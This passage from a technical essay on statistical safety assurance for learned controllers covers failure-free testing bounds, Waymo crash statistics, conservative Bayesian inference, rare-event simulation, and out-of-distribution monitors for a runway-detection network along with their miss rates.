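where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. For rare failures the solution is again a constant divided by n. The constant is 3.0 for no failures, 4.7 for one, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 17.0 for ten. One failure thus raises the number of trials needed for the same bound by 58%.

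Developers usually respond to a failure by changing the controller. The new version has its own failure probability p, so strictly the count of failure-free tests restarts at zero. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If a developer submits twenty versions whose failure rates all equal the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A bound for the version that passed therefore means little unless the developer also discloses how many versions failed.

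### Three classic results

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, engineers at NASA, worked through this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They treated the software as a black box with a constant failure rate and concluded that nobody could test for rates of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour, even with many copies running in parallel. They also considered building several versions and letting them vote. The very low failure rate expected from this approach depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming this independence takes as much testing as confirming the failure rate directly.

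In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A Bayesian assessor starts with a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate, called a prior, and updates it with test results. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an assessor who starts with almost no opinion and sees t hours without failure should give only about even odds of another t hours without failure. To be confident of a billion failure-free hours after a thousand-hour test, an assessor must have been nearly that confident before the test. The result also assumes a constant failure rate and an unchanging system.

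The best-known calculation for cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. Showing that driverless cars have a death rate 20% lower than human drivers takes far more miles, because the test has to distinguish two similar rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives RAND's figure for this as 4.97 billion miles, in which cars with the lower rate would cause about 43 deaths.

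The RAND calculation assumes that all miles are interchangeable and that the car does not change during testing. In practice, developers update the software and move into new cities while they test. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation, arguing that a simple safety subsystem may largely determine the car's overall failure rate and stay the same while the learned parts change.

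### What Waymo's mileage supports

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026, nearly reaching the RAND threshold. Its published crash rates correspond to about 183 crashes in which somebody was hurt and three with a serious injury or a death. The table adds 95% upper bounds, calculated with the formula above, and Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. All rates are per million miles.

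| Outcome and area | Crashes | Measured rate | 95% upper bound | Human benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury, all areas | about 183 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death, all areas | about 3 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| Serious injury or death, Los Angeles | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Serious injury or death, Austin | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Serious injury or death, Atlanta | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

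The evidence on injuries is strong because, with 183 events, the upper bound is only 13% above the measured rate and far below the human benchmark. For serious crashes, the bound is 2.6 times the measured rate but still about a seventh of the benchmark. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but the upper bound there is higher than the human rate, so that record alone can't show that the cars are safer.

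Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. The serious category includes deaths, so its upper bound of 2.9 per 100 million miles also applies to fatal crashes. Even if none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the bound would be 1.1, about the same as the national rate that RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The comparison is rough, because Waymo's figure counts crashes on city streets and the national rate counts deaths on all roads. Waymo advises against national benchmarks because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

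All these figures depend on what counts as a failure. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, since police data for human drivers leave them out too. When it can't obtain a police report, it marks the case as unknown in the serious category, so the count of three could be too low. Its comparison also covers only surface streets. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo reported that crash to federal regulators, but the surface-street comparison excludes it. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted only crashes it judged serious enough to report to the police, which were 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars. Driverless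 Waymos accounted for 64 of these police-reportable crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million miles.

The bounds also describe an average over the past. Waymo's September 2026 figures combine every software release and all five areas, none of which gets much snow, so they don't bound the failure rate of the latest release, or of any release in a Minnesota winter.

Zhao and colleagues argue against using a falling disengagement rate as evidence that a self-driving car is safe. Companies that test with a human behind the wheel record a disengagement each time the human takes over from the car. Disengagements happen more often than fatal crashes, so they are easier to count, and their rate usually falls as the software improves. But some drivers take over when they don't need to, and some dangerous moments go unnoticed because nothing happened to be in the way. A driver who has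 come to trust the car may also intervene less, which lowers the rate without making the car safer. A single bad update can also end years of improvement, while a forecast fitted to the old data keeps predicting progress until failures start to occur.

### Stating only part of a belief

Developers usually know something about a car before it goes on the road. For instance, they may have verified a simple emergency-stop system or watched similar designs succeed. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which nobody knows enough to specify. Analysts tend to pick a mathematically convenient shape, and with few or no failures to outweigh it, that choice can determine the answer.

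Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires much less from the assessor. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the unknown quantity X is the probability of a fatal crash per mile, and the method has three steps.

First, the assessor states a partial belief that the car's failure rate X meets an engineering goal ε with probability θ, so Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ. The assessor also states a lower bound on the failure rate, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors fit these statements.

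Next, the analyst finds which of these priors gives the least confidence in the claim after the test. Suppose the claim is X ≤ p, with p larger than ε, and the test had no fatalities. The worst prior puts the whole favourable share θ at ε, because any lower value would make a clean record more likely, and the record would then count more strongly for the car. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because of all the values that contradict the claim, those are the hardest for a clean record to rule out. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other prior consistent with the stated belief gives less confidence in the claim.

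Then the test data update this two-point prior by Bayes' theorem. After n clean miles, the confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In their main example, p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the goal ε is a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure of the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 2.11. Each clean mile multiplies them by about 1 + (p − ε), so the number of miles required is

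n = ln(2.11) / (p − ε) ≈ 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million.

That is a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who is only 10% sure that the goal is met starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles to raise those odds by the required factor of 171. CBI and the RAND calculation agree when the assessor starts at roughly even odds.

The prior reduces the number of test miles needed. In the 69-million-mile case, before any driving, the assessor was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than people, and the driving added only the last five percentage points. That 90% needs justification, which Zhao and colleagues suggest basing on safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. They also propose checking what share of earlier systems with similar evidence turned out to be as good as promised, but few learned controllers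 have such a track record.

CBI also does little to help show that a system meets aviation's failure-rate limits. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the system meets a goal of 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, the formula still requires 830 million failure-free hours to support a claim of 10⁻⁹. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim below the goal, ε, because the assessor gave no reason to believe the rate is any lower.

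A single fatality raises the requirement for the same claim and the same 90% belief from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, compared with 435 million under the ordinary bound for one failure. After a failure, the worst prior puts the favourable 90% at the floor instead of at ε, and Zhao and colleagues set that floor at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A car that good would almost never have killed anyone, so the death nearly refutes the favourable belief. The floor has no effect on the result when there have been no deaths, but after one death, lowering it by a factor of a hundred adds another 420 million miles.

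### A worst case for one question only

Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing the worst prior from one question to answer another, because it can be optimistic for the second question.

Suppose the assessor in the example, after 275 million clean miles, wants the expected failure rate instead of the confidence in a bound. The earlier prior put its doubtful 10% just above the human rate. At that rate, 275 million clean miles would be very unlikely, so the test removes nearly all of that doubt and the expected rate is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. A different prior, equally consistent with the stated belief, puts the doubtful 10% at about a third of the human rate. Much more of the doubt then remains after the test, and the expected rate is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, so the answer from the reused prior was a third too low.

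The opposite mistake is to answer the original question with the prior that is worst for the expected rate. By this point, that prior has all its weight below the human rate, so it implies certainty that the car is no worse than people. The proper worst-case prior leaves about a 0.6% chance that the car is worse.

Both mistakes are easy to make because each calculation uses a prior that an analyst can truthfully call worst-case. An analyst who calls an estimate conservative therefore has to say which quantity it is conservative about.

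### Hard roads and easy roads

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) criticises an assumption common to the RAND calculation and CBI, that all miles are equivalent. Under that assumption, a million miles on a quiet motorway count as much as a million in city rain.

His alternative gives each operating condition its own failure rate and its own share of the mileage, and treats both as uncertain. He tests it on an invented example with five conditions, whose unrealistically high failure rates make the effect easy to see. Before any driving, the hardest condition has an expected failure probability of 0.0066 per mile and makes up 10% of the mileage, compared with 0.0013 and 40% for the easiest. Five cars then drive a combined 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the hardest condition.

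| Claim about failures per mile | Confidence before driving | Single rate, full prior | CBI, as Popov computed it | Five conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at most 0.001 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| at most 0.002 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 53.6% | 36.1% |
| at most 0.003 | 82.1% | 91.2% | 92.6% | 76.3% |

After 500 miles without an accident, confidence in each claim under the five-condition model is lower than it was before the test, while under the single-rate model it is higher.

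The CBI entries for 0.002 and 0.003 are too high. Popov's calculation places all the prior confidence at a failure probability of 0.001, although his prior assigns only 2.8% to values that low. With the confidence placed correctly, CBI gives 41.2% and 82.1%, the same as before the driving. The five-condition results are still lower, so the objection still holds, but the gap is smaller.

The estimate becomes more pessimistic because the mix of roads changes. The clean miles lowered the expected failure rate in every condition, and with the original mix they would have lowered the overall rate from 0.0023 to about 0.0020. But Popov's method also uses the test miles to estimate where the cars will drive in future. This raises the hardest condition's share from 10% to 23%, and the overall rate to about 0.0025.

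This is reasonable if the 500 miles were ordinary service. If the test team had deliberately sought out hard roads, the miles would be weak evidence of where customers will drive. The same updating can also lower the estimated failure rate. If the cars had driven all 500 miles in the easiest condition, the five-condition model would have roughly halved the overall rate, to about 0.0012, with no new miles on hard roads. Splitting the roads into conditions therefore does not guarantee a conservative estimate. The shares have to come from data on actual use, or the analyst can quote the failure rate in the worst condition alone, much as aviation authorities do for weather that an aeroplane is built to handle.

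Popov also finds CBI too pessimistic once accidents occur. With two accidents in the same 500 miles, CBI's confidence that the rate is at most 0.002 falls to about 3 in 100,000, again because of its sensitivity to the floor. The five-condition model still gives 34%.

Zhao and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism. Their basic method assumes unchanging conditions, and they offer a separate calculation for a car that moves to a new city, but it doesn't help when the mix of roads shifts within one city. Popov acknowledges a weakness in his own model, which assumes that results in one condition carry no information about the others. A braking fault, for example, could cause crashes in both rain and sunshine. The single-rate model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that a failure-free mile in any condition is equally good evidence about all conditions. The truth presumably lies between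 these two assumptions. Whichever model an analyst prefers, recording mileage by condition takes little effort and allows a later recalculation with a different mix.

### Simulated trials

A simulator can run more trials than any fleet. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If n simulated landings are drawn in the proportions expected in service and all succeed, the 3/n bound applies to the failure probability inside the simulator. Reaching 10⁻⁹ still takes 3 billion landings, and each one requires rendering hundreds of images for the runway camera. Rare-event simulation is meant to estimate the failure probability from far fewer landings.

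One method, importance sampling, makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Suppose one landing in a million has a low sun directly behind a wet runway, and the controller fails on one in a thousand of those. The contribution to the failure probability is 10⁻⁹, and ordinary simulation would need a billion landings to produce one such failure on average. If the analyst simulates only these landings, 100,000 runs produce about 100 failures. Each one counts for a millionth, because the condition is a million times rarer in service. The estimate is

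(100 / 100,000) × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹,

with a standard error of about 10%.

Another method, multilevel splitting, divides the path to failure into stages. The analyst might track how far the aircraft has drifted from its approach path and choose nine thresholds so that one run in ten completes each stage. Runs that reach a threshold become starting points for new runs, with fresh gusts and sensor noise. Multiplying the nine fractions gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. Under ideal conditions, this takes about 73,000 runs in total for a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 100 billion for ordinary simulation.

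Both methods rely on knowing something about how the controller fails. Splitting works well when danger builds up gradually, as it does when wind pushes an aircraft off course. But a network that mistakes a taxiway for the runway can turn a perfect approach into a dangerous one between two images, with too few runs passing through the intermediate stages to be counted. Importance sampling requires the analyst to guess which conditions are dangerous. Failures that the altered simulation never reaches add nothing to the estimate or its calculated error, so the estimate can look precise but be far too low.

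This matters most when no simulated run fails. The correction weights average 1 over the altered simulation, so making some conditions more common gives others weights above 1. Without evidence about where the failures are, a guaranteed bound must allow for all of them occurring where the weights are largest. After n altered runs with no failure, that bound can't be lower than the 3/n from ordinary simulation. Importance sampling saves runs when some of them fail, or when the analyst can defend an assumption about where the failures are.

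The simulator also has to resemble the world closely enough. Let δ be the largest difference, over all possible events, between an event's probability in reality and its probability in the simulator. Then

P(failure in reality) ≤ P(failure in the simulator) + δ.

To support a limit of 10⁻⁹, δ would have to be below 10⁻⁹, and comparing the simulator with reality at that precision takes billions of real landings. A bound on the ratio of real to simulated probabilities is easier to work with. If no event is more than ten times as likely in reality as in the simulator, the real failure probability is at most ten times the simulated one. But no such bound exists if the real camera produces some kind of lens flare that the simulator can't. For a learned controller, the simulator needs both realistic physics and images that trigger the same mistakes as real ones.

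To study fatal crashes without waiting for new ones, Waymo researchers used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the situations in which human drivers have fatal crashes, but not about crashes that only a machine would cause, because the sample contains none.

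Popov criticizes scenario-based testing more broadly, because developers generate many synthetic cases from a small number of real ones. He argues that without a statistical link to how often each case occurs, passing every case does not give an expected number of deaths. Zhao and colleagues leave simulated miles out of n and use them to strengthen θ, the assessor's belief before the road test. But if a flaw in the simulator leads an assessor to wrongly raise θ from 0.1 to 0.9, the road test shrinks from 476 million miles to 69 million.

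## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and counting the ones missed

Test landings bound only p, the failure rate on familiar landings, no matter how many an analyst collects. The estimate also depends on u, the frequency of unfamiliar landings, and m, the share of them that the monitor misses. Measuring m is much harder than building a monitor, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs.

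### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by whether they check the operational design domain, the distribution of the inputs, or the model's own signals. They built a simple monitor of each kind for a network that finds the runway in an image.

The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's measured position and attitude with the limits of the approach cone and flags the image if any value lies outside them. Engineers can verify this range check line by line, but it can't check the ODD's requirement for clear daylight because the data set has no record of the weather.

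The distribution monitor reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail. Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to each property's values in the training images and set limits at extreme quantiles, such as the outermost 1%. In flight, software would calculate the same four numbers and flag an image if any fell outside its limits.

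A desert runway in ordinary light could pass all four checks. Cima and colleagues explain that abnormal numbers are evidence of an abnormal image, but that such an image can also have normal numbers, because reducing it to a few numbers discards information. They also warn that a dark image automatically brightened until it passes a brightness check may contain less detail than one taken in good light.

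The third monitor uses box abstraction. For each runway it detects, the network produces a list of numbers in the last layer before its output. Dario and colleagues ran the trained network on the training images, kept only the lists from correct detections, and divided them into groups. For each group, they recorded the smallest and largest values at each position in the list, and these ranges form a box. In flight, the monitor flags a detection whose numbers lie outside every box.

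A box also accepts combinations that never occurred in training. If a group contains the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), its box runs from 1 to 3 in both positions and so includes (1, 3). Using smaller groups reduces the number of unseen combinations accepted but causes more false alarms. Other monitors of this kind use the network's confidence score or the disagreement within an ensemble.

### The runway detection experiment

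Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 more runways, including some images taken from outside the approach cone. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or marked a rectangle that didn't match the correct one. Two rectangles matched if their overlap was at least 70% of the total area they covered together.

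They scored the monitors with three measures, each a share of all test images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network was wrong and the monitor accepted the image.
- Availability cost is the share on which the network was right and the monitor rejected the image.

The last column below follows from the other three.

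| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Input distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Box abstraction | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors cut undetected errors from 0.202 to 0.105 of all images. They also rejected 39% of the images that the network got right, which gives the availability cost of 0.311 as a share of all images. In total, they rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so most of the safety gain came from rejecting so many images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the accepted images.

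The box monitor was the most selective: 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with about 22% for each of the others. This is a slightly unfair measure of the ODD monitor, which is meant to reject images outside the approved conditions even if the network handles them correctly.

Dario and colleagues take the combined gain as evidence that the monitors complement each other. If the three monitors caught errors independently, about 49% of errors would escape all of them, and 52% did in the experiment. Monitors that rejected images at random would produce a similar pattern, so the gain is weak evidence that each kind of monitor catches a different type of error. Dario and colleagues also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

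A second experiment used test images corrupted in five ways at three strengths, 33,180 images in total. The corruptions didn't change the recorded aircraft positions, so the ODD monitor could not respond to them. The table shows some of the results for the other two monitors working together.

| Corruption | Images the network got wrong | Share of those errors missed | Share of all images not flagged |
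| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frosted blur, mild | 27% | 68% | 69% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 71% | 67% |
| Frosted blur, strong | 41% | 25% | 23% |
| Fog, mild | 24% | 52% | 53% |
| Fog, strong | 29% | 3% | 4% |
| Random noise, mild | 32% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Random noise, strong | 82% | 0% | 0% |

If every corrupted image counts as unfamiliar, the last column is the miss rate m, measured per image. It ranges from 0 to 69% with the same two monitors and settings. The monitors caught every error under strong noise because they rejected every image. They also rejected almost every image with mild noise, although the network was right on 68% of them. In each row, the share of errors missed is close to the share of all images accepted. Among corrupted images, a flag was therefore a poor indicator of whether the network was wrong.

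Frosted blur is the worrying case. As the blur increased from mild to medium strength, the network's errors rose from 27% to 39% of images, but the monitors still missed about 70% of those errors.

The box monitor alone missed 94% of the errors under strong noise. This is probably because it checks only the numbers attached to a detection, so it has nothing to check when the network finds no runway.

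### False alarms and misses

Many monitors calculate a score s for each input, with higher values for stranger inputs, and flag the input if s exceeds a threshold t. Engineers usually choose t from familiar data, for example so that 5% of held-out familiar images exceed it. The two error rates are

a = P(s > t, given a familiar input) and m = P(s ≤ t, given an unfamiliar input).

The familiar data fix a, at least approximately, but they contain no information about m. If unfamiliar inputs come in several kinds, with shares v₁, v₂ and so on, then

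m = v₁·m₁ + v₂·m₂ + …

At the rates in the table, the same monitor with the same threshold misses 35% of inputs when they are an even mix of mild frosted blur and strong noise, and 62% when nine in ten are blurred.

A test set of unfamiliar inputs can be a poor substitute for those that will occur in service. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the model's training data. Such benchmarks usually report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Correcting the test set raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The opposite mistake, filling the test set with strong noise that is easy to detect, is harder to notice because it produces an excellent score.

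Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors make errors partly because of what they measure. Some flag inputs on which the model is uncertain, but a model can also be uncertain about a familiar runway in poor light. Others flag inputs whose internal features are far from those of the training data. A network trained to find runway corners may retain little information about terrain in its features, so a desert and a meadow could have similar features. Li and colleagues find that these errors persist with larger models, more data, and training on examples of outliers.

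Even the false-alarm rate holds only while familiar inputs stay the same. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports detectors whose false-alarm rate reached four times its intended value after the data drifted. One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold to recent inputs, but nobody has labelled these as familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose a new cluster of images appears in the log. It might be familiar scenery in a new season or something the network can't handle, and the unlabelled images could be identical in both cases. A method that keeps false alarms low in the first case has to accept the cluster, so it misses the cluster in the second. The same paper proves that, without further assumptions, no method that works without labels can guarantee both the false-alarm rate and full detection power.

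Both rates in the inequality must also be measured per landing, not per image. If a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each image, independently of the others, then 95% of landings with 300 images will have at least one false alarm. Engineers can require several flags in a row before the fallback takes over, which lowers a but raises m.

### Whether detection can be learned

No test set covers every unfamiliar input, but a mathematical guarantee might. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data of any origin. In their model, an unknown share α of the inputs in service is unfamiliar, which corresponds to u. Leaving aside the task of classifying familiar inputs, a detector's error is

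(1 − α)·(false-alarm rate) + α·(miss rate).

Detection is learnable if one algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation under consideration as the training data grow.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't learnable from familiar data alone if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose some images could be either, and they make up 30% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If a fraction α of all images is unfamiliar, accepting the ambiguous images adds 0.5α to a detector's error rate, and rejecting them adds 0.3(1 − α). Accepting them is better only if α is below 0.375. Familiar data gives no information about α, so training on it can't determine which choice is better.

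Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, standard neural networks can learn to detect unfamiliar ones only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. Without other assumptions, the algorithm would have to see almost all the familiar images in training. A follow-up, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so leaving the detection threshold unset doesn't help.

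Both papers also describe cases where detection is learnable, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) add more in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Garov and Chaudhuri let an algorithm collect familiar examples until it has enough, even if nobody can say in advance how many it will need. If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the detector accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, so m is zero, and its false-alarm rate falls as examples accumulate. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, the algorithm can calculate beforehand a limit on the number of examples it needs.

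This guarantee on the miss rate requires knowing τ. Fog thickens and lenses get dirty gradually, so there may be no gap between familiar and unfamiliar runway images. The number of examples needed can also be enormous. If covering the familiar range takes ten steps along each feature, four features require up to 10,000 examples and sixteen require up to 10¹⁶.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that without a gap or a similar assumption, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, where α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 0.99%, compared with an error of 1% for having no monitor at all. They suggest that detectors work better in practice because real data have helpful structure. This is plausible, but an applicant who relies on that structure still has to describe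 it and give evidence for it.

### A guarantee calculated from familiar samples

In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran (2022) offer a bound that seems to avoid these obstacles. They aim to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that a detector classifies unfamiliar inputs as familiar with probability less than ε.

Prashant and Easwaran trained a variational autoencoder on 1,600 images from the CARLA driving simulator, all showing one dry, bright stretch of road. This network compresses each image into 16 numbers, learns a probability distribution over them, and can generate new images from such numbers. They then used 200 of the images to measure how densely familiar images fill each part of this 16-dimensional space. Their detector flags an input that falls where the density is too low.

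To obtain ε, they drew N samples from the autoencoder's learned distribution and counted the number r that the detector flagged. With L = ln(1/δ), the basic formula is

ε = [r + L + √(L² + 2rL)] / N.

With a million samples and δ = 10⁻⁶, the detector flagged 43,235, and they report a bound of 4.3%.

But all the samples come from a distribution fitted to familiar images, so the share flagged is a false-alarm rate on artificial familiar data, and the calculation uses no unfamiliar inputs. For example, a detector that never flags anything misses every unfamiliar input, but it has r = 0, so for the same N and δ the formula gives a bound of about 0.003%. A detector that flags everything misses none, but its bound is 100%.

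Prashant and Easwaran acknowledge that sampling from the unfamiliar distribution is infeasible, so they use the learned one. In their reported trials, they check whether ε exceeds the share of samples flagged, but don't give a miss rate for rainy or dark scenes. They also reduce r by 2.75% to allow for the detector's expected mistakes. With enough samples, the adjusted result settles below the true flagging rate, so it isn't a reliable upper bound even on false alarms.

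Relying on density is another weakness, because deep generative models can assign a higher likelihood to an unfamiliar data set than to their own training data. Nalisnick and colleagues found this in 2019, according to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

### The residual probability

Cima and colleagues ask for a careful analysis to quantify the "residual probability" of unfamiliar data going undetected. Their report is not binding guidance, but it states the requirement plainly. In the inequality, this probability is u·m. Splitting it by kind of input shows how much of it an applicant can measure:

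u·m = u₁·m₁ + u₂·m₂ + … + u₀·m₀,

where the numbered kinds are on the applicant's list and u₀ covers everything that nobody thought to list.

The applicant can collect examples of a listed kind of unfamiliar input and count how many the monitor misses. If the monitor flags all of 300 desert landings, its miss rate for landings like those is at most 1% with 95% confidence. With twenty kinds on the list, each bound needs 99.75% confidence for all twenty to hold together with 95% confidence. That takes about 600 landings of each kind, all flagged, or 12,000 altogether.

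An applicant who has 600 desert landings could also use them to test the controller, or to retrain it before testing it on new landings. If the controller performs well enough, deserts count as familiar and are included in p. Measuring the monitor's miss rate is most useful for conditions in which the controller should never be in charge, such as a cracked lens.

There are no examples of unlisted conditions to measure m₀ from, so the cautious value is 1. Suppose deserts make up 1% of landings and the monitor misses at most 1% of them, while unlisted conditions occur on one landing in a thousand. Deserts then contribute at most 10⁻⁴ to the residual probability, and unlisted conditions contribute 10⁻³, so a better desert detector would barely change the total. An applicant can therefore meet the requirement for a stated list of conditions, but beyond that list the result depends on how often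 unlisted conditions occur.

### Estimating u from operating logs

A fleet's logs record how often the monitor raised a flag. If φ is the share of landings flagged, false alarms and correct detections add up to

φ = (1 − u)·a + u·(1 − m), which gives u = (φ − a) / (1 − m − a),

provided that m + a is less than 1. Suppose the monitor flags 6% of landings and its false-alarm rate is 5%. The same log then fits very different values of u:

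| Assumed miss rate m | Implied u | Implied u·m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1% | 0 |
| 50% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 69% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 20% | 18% |

Flags alone therefore give only a lower limit on u, and an upper limit requires an upper limit on m. The estimates of u are also sensitive to the false-alarm rate, a. If a has drifted from 5% to 5.5%, every estimate falls by about half.

Reviewing the flagged landings by hand removes the false alarms but not the undercount. Reviewers would find that a share u·(1 − m) of all landings is both unfamiliar and flagged. An analyst who mistakes that share for u and multiplies it by m gets u·m·(1 − m) instead of u·m. If u is 1% and m is 90%, the estimate is 0.09% when the true value is 0.9%. Once m exceeds 50%, the estimate falls as the monitor misses more unfamiliar landings, and it reaches zero if the monitor never raises a flag.

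To fix this, reviewers check landings chosen at random, whether or not the monitor flagged them. They compare each one with the written boundary of what counts as familiar, and count those that are both unfamiliar and unflagged. This count gives an upper bound on u·m without separate estimates of u and m. If 3,000 randomly chosen landings include no such case, u·m is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. As with test landings, no practical sample would be large enough to bring this bound down to 10⁻⁹.

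Reviewers can also miss things, such as faint noise that affects the network but not a person. For some conditions, records are more reliable than images. An airport database lists the width of every runway, so an analyst can count landings on unusually wide ones without looking at the images.

The bound of 0.1% also assumes that the landings are independent. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and worn sensor mountings among the causes of unfamiliar data, and such a fault can affect every landing by one aircraft until someone repairs it. The sample should therefore cover many aircraft and dates.

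Analysts can account for conditions that nobody listed by using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. They sort the logged landings into kinds by runway, terrain, light and weather, and count the kinds that occurred exactly once. If there are 12 of these in 10,000 landings, the next landing has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being a kind absent from the log. This figure, called the Good–Turing estimate, is a best estimate, so a conservative figure needs an added margin. It also covers only differences that the log records.

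## Learned estimates of uncertainty in place of the worst case

The inequality counts every missed unfamiliar landing as a failure, so it uses a failure probability of 1 for these landings. Learned estimators are meant to replace that 1 with an estimate of the actual probability, g, calculated from the network's behaviour.

### From a score to a probability

Some networks output a spread along with each answer. For each coordinate of a runway corner, the network gives a position μ and a standard deviation σ. Training minimises

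(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ,

where y is the true coordinate. If σ is too small, the first term is large whenever the answer is wrong. If σ is too large, the second term is larger than it needs to be. The lowest total comes from a σ that matches the typical error on images of that kind. If the errors follow a bell curve, σ also gives the chance of any particular error: 4.6% for an error beyond two standard deviations, and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for one beyond six.

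In an ensemble, disagreement between the networks adds to the spread of the combined prediction. Suppose five networks place a corner at pixels 10, 10, 11, 12 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The variance of their answers is 0.8, which represents missing knowledge. Adding the average of their own variances, which is 1 and represents chance variation, gives a total variance of 1.8, or a standard deviation of about 1.3 pixels.

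A direct failure predictor is a classifier that outputs the chance of failure without estimating the spread. Developers train it on many recorded runs, each labeled safe or unsafe.

Raw scores need calibration before anyone can read them as probabilities. The analyst groups held-out cases with similar scores and counts the failures in each group. If 30 of 1,000 cases with scores near 0.1 ended in failure, a score of 0.1 means a 3% probability of failure. That conversion holds for new cases only if they resemble the held-out ones.

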